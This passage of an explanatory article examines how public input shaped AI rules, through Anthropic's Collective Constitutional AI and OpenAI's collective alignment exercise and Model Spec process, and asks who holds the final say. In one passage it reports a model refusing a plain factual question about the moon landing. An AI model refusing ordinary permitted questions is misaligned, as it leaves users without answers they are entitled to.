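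Participants voted on short statements through Polis, a platform for online deliberation, and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers started with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants contributed 1,127. After the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, 275 remained. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That reason is weaker for today's AI agents, which can use tools such as email, and people might well disagree about whether agents should use them to inform the police.

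To choose among the 275, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then calculated each statement's *group-aware consensus*:

consensus = P(agree, in group A) × P(agree, in group B)

Multiplying the two figures protects a small group from a large one. Suppose group A contains 80 per cent of participants. If 95 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B agree with a statement, it has 84 per cent support overall but scores only 0.38. A statement with 86 per cent support in each group scores 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the researchers would have kept only the second statement, although the two have almost the same overall support.

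The drawback is that statements that divide the groups drop out, though developers may need guidance most on those topics. If people disagree about whether a chatbot should criticise religion, the constitution will probably contain no rule on it, and the model's behaviour will depend on the rest of its training.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They acknowledge that there was no "true" number. Matching Anthropic's total made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail, but the length of Anthropic's constitution then determined how much of the public's list was kept.

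Editing the statements also changed their influence. The researchers merged similar ones so that no idea would get extra weight because several people had proposed it. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, repeats some ideas, and the word "harmless" alone appears six times. The researchers also turned each statement into an instruction for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This slightly changes the request, because someone who wants a respectful chatbot may be satisfied with ordinary politeness and may not want it to be as respectful as possible if that makes it less frank.

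### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues estimate that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlap. The estimate is a matter of judgement, since they had to decide, for example, whether a rule against sexual harassment matches a broader one against harassing responses. Anthropic drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry safety practices and other organisations' principles for its version. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and flexibility towards people with disabilities. It also mostly describes behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focuses more on behaviour to avoid.

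They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed almost identically on tests of language understanding (72.3 per cent for the public's constitution and 72.4 for Anthropic's) and mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

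It also answered some factual questions that the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Its answers to questions about political opinions were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to take a position more often. Both results are consistent with the public's emphasis on objectivity.

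In a separate comparison, workers from a commercial platform talked to both models and chose the responses they preferred. They saw little difference in helpfulness. The models' harm scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means one would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better.

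These results are good evidence that a developer can use the public's principles without making a model noticeably less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and the workers who compared the models weren't the people who had supplied the principles.

The participants also voted on each principle separately, so they never decided what the model should do when two principles conflict. For example, if a user asks for feedback on a poor business plan, the most honest answer may not be the kindest. The participants had supplied honesty and kindness as features, but not how much weight to give each. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, and say that real applications will need much more human input on them.

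The constitution for Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024, included a new principle encouraging respect for disability rights. Chalkidis thinks this principle most likely came from the public's constitution. If so, members of the public improved Anthropic's list, but the company still chose which of their principles to adopt.

### OpenAI's comparison of people with its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an exercise in which people judged a chatbot's answers instead of writing principles for it.

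About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers, designing three of the four to cover different views of how best to respond. Participants could propose their own criteria, but they could rank only the answers OpenAI provided.

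OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the rules in the Model Spec, which it hadn't asked participants to read. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

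The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret on its own. If it counts pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree on half of them on average. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with one another. If two participants typically agreed on 75 per cent of pairs, the Spec would match a typical participant better than another participant does, but if they agreed on 95 per cent, it would be a poor match.

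Another difficulty, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that GPT-5 had already learned from data about human preferences, and this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement with the public may therefore come from this training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could test this by asking the model to apply a deliberately altered Spec. If agreement barely fell, the original figure would be weak evidence about the Spec itself.

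OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response if there are many more participants.

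Whoever drafts the rule has to guess how far a preference extends. Someone who prefers a blunt answer about astrology may not want one about religion. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so it can't be sure that participants would recognise their own views in them. Collective Constitutional AI had the opposite problem, because its participants approved general rules without seeing the answers those rules would produce.

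OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article on an AI news site, OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences, declined to allow tailored political content, and deferred a change on erotica for adults. OpenAI was more willing to change rules that users can override than those at the top of its hierarchy.

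### Who writes the rules now

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company revises the Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and dozens have written parts of the text. The company's researchers, engineers, lawyers and specialists in safety and policy are among those who comment on it. The experts with a formal role are thus OpenAI's own. Members of the public can send feedback or publish criticism, and OpenAI says this has led to many changes, but staff from across the company approve the final version.

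The Model Spec separates constraints from weights more clearly than a list of principles does. *Hard rules*, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb, apply whatever a user or business customer asks for. *Defaults* apply only until somebody changes them. For example, the model shouldn't normally insult people, but a user can ask it to make fun of them. Users can therefore set many of the weights themselves, which a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car can't do. This also limits what a public consultation can achieve, because the rules the public is most likely to change are the ones individual users can already override.

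OpenAI's own interests also affect the rules. The *Model Spec* (2025) sets out three goals, which help to settle ambiguities in the rest of the document. One is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm so that it can keep operating. The public benefits from some of this caution, since a company that ignores the law may harm people. But no participant in the 2025 exercise voted for the aim of avoiding embarrassment, which is different from giving people the answers they want.

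Anthropic also keeps the drafting of Claude's principles within the company. Chalkidis found that the documentation for the 2025 Claude models contained little new information about who chose the principles. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with feedback from outside experts. The estimated 50 per cent overlap with the public's principles applies to the earlier document, so it doesn't show how closely the new one matches public opinion.

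The table compares who supplied each input.

| | Questions or cases | Constraints | Weights | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | Company, users or raters | Company guidelines | Raters, under company instructions | Company |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers and participants | Researchers' moderation rules and cut-off | Mostly left to the model | Researchers |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | OpenAI | OpenAI | Implied by participants' rankings, where OpenAI accepted them | OpenAI |
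| Model Spec in 2026 | OpenAI, with public feedback | OpenAI | OpenAI sets defaults, which users can often change | OpenAI |

The public contributed most freely in Collective Constitutional AI, where people could propose rules in their own words. The public couldn't overrule the company in any of the four cases. OpenAI's arrangement resembles the filtering method for self-driving cars, in which experts set limits and the public chooses within them. But OpenAI writes its own limits and also decides whether to follow the public's choices within them, whereas a carmaker in Germany can't repeal the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

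### Why companies keep the final say

OpenAI gives several reasons for not adopting the participants' preferences automatically. People considered each request in isolation, so they had no reason to consider what would happen if a chatbot gave millions of similar answers. A single political message written for a young farmer may seem harmless, but a campaign that sends a different message to every voter could manipulate an election. Participants who approved of erotica for adults weren't asked to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI also has to consider whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends, and whether a change would work in practice.

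OpenAI adds that many departments review each change because no single person can keep track of all the behaviour it wants, the training process and the consequences. A randomly chosen member of the public would find this even harder. These are strong reasons not to treat the result of a short survey as an instruction.

Critics reply that consultation without power isn't democratic. Bachmann and colleagues object that a few people make most of the important decisions in AI development, while those who provide the data usually lack recognition, pay and real influence over how companies use it. They list decisions earlier in development that the public could help make, including whether to build a system for a particular purpose, which data to collect, how to label it and what the system should optimise. In their exercises, both companies instead asked about the behaviour of chatbots they had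 already decided to build.

Bachmann and colleagues also want their proposed council, which would weight different groups' views, to stop companies from using technical arguments to override the public. This goes too far if it means ignoring such arguments. A rule that depends on a user's age won't work if the model can't detect age, even if the public supports the rule. But the critics are right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own technical arguments.

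OpenAI's reasons show that somebody with more information should be able to overrule a survey, but not that it has to be OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. A regulator or a citizens' panel could hear the company's evidence about mass persuasion and then decide. OpenAI could also have told the participants about that risk and asked them to rank the answers again. It has published the data from the exercise, so outsiders can check how it interpreted people's views, but they can't reverse its decisions.

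Dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot, as a company might point out, but the six model families in Chalkidis's survey may not offer them clearly different values. People whom a chatbot affects indirectly, such as voters who receive political messages written with it, can't switch at all.

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution, with examples and rulings that work like case law. But in most democracies, voters choose the legislature and independent courts interpret its laws, whereas OpenAI writes the rules, interprets them and trains the model to follow them. Even if the public could vote on the text, the company would still control whether the vote had any effect, because its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the model to break it. OpenAI has released tests that measure how well its models comply. A public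 body with authority over the rules would need to run such tests itself, on the models that people use.
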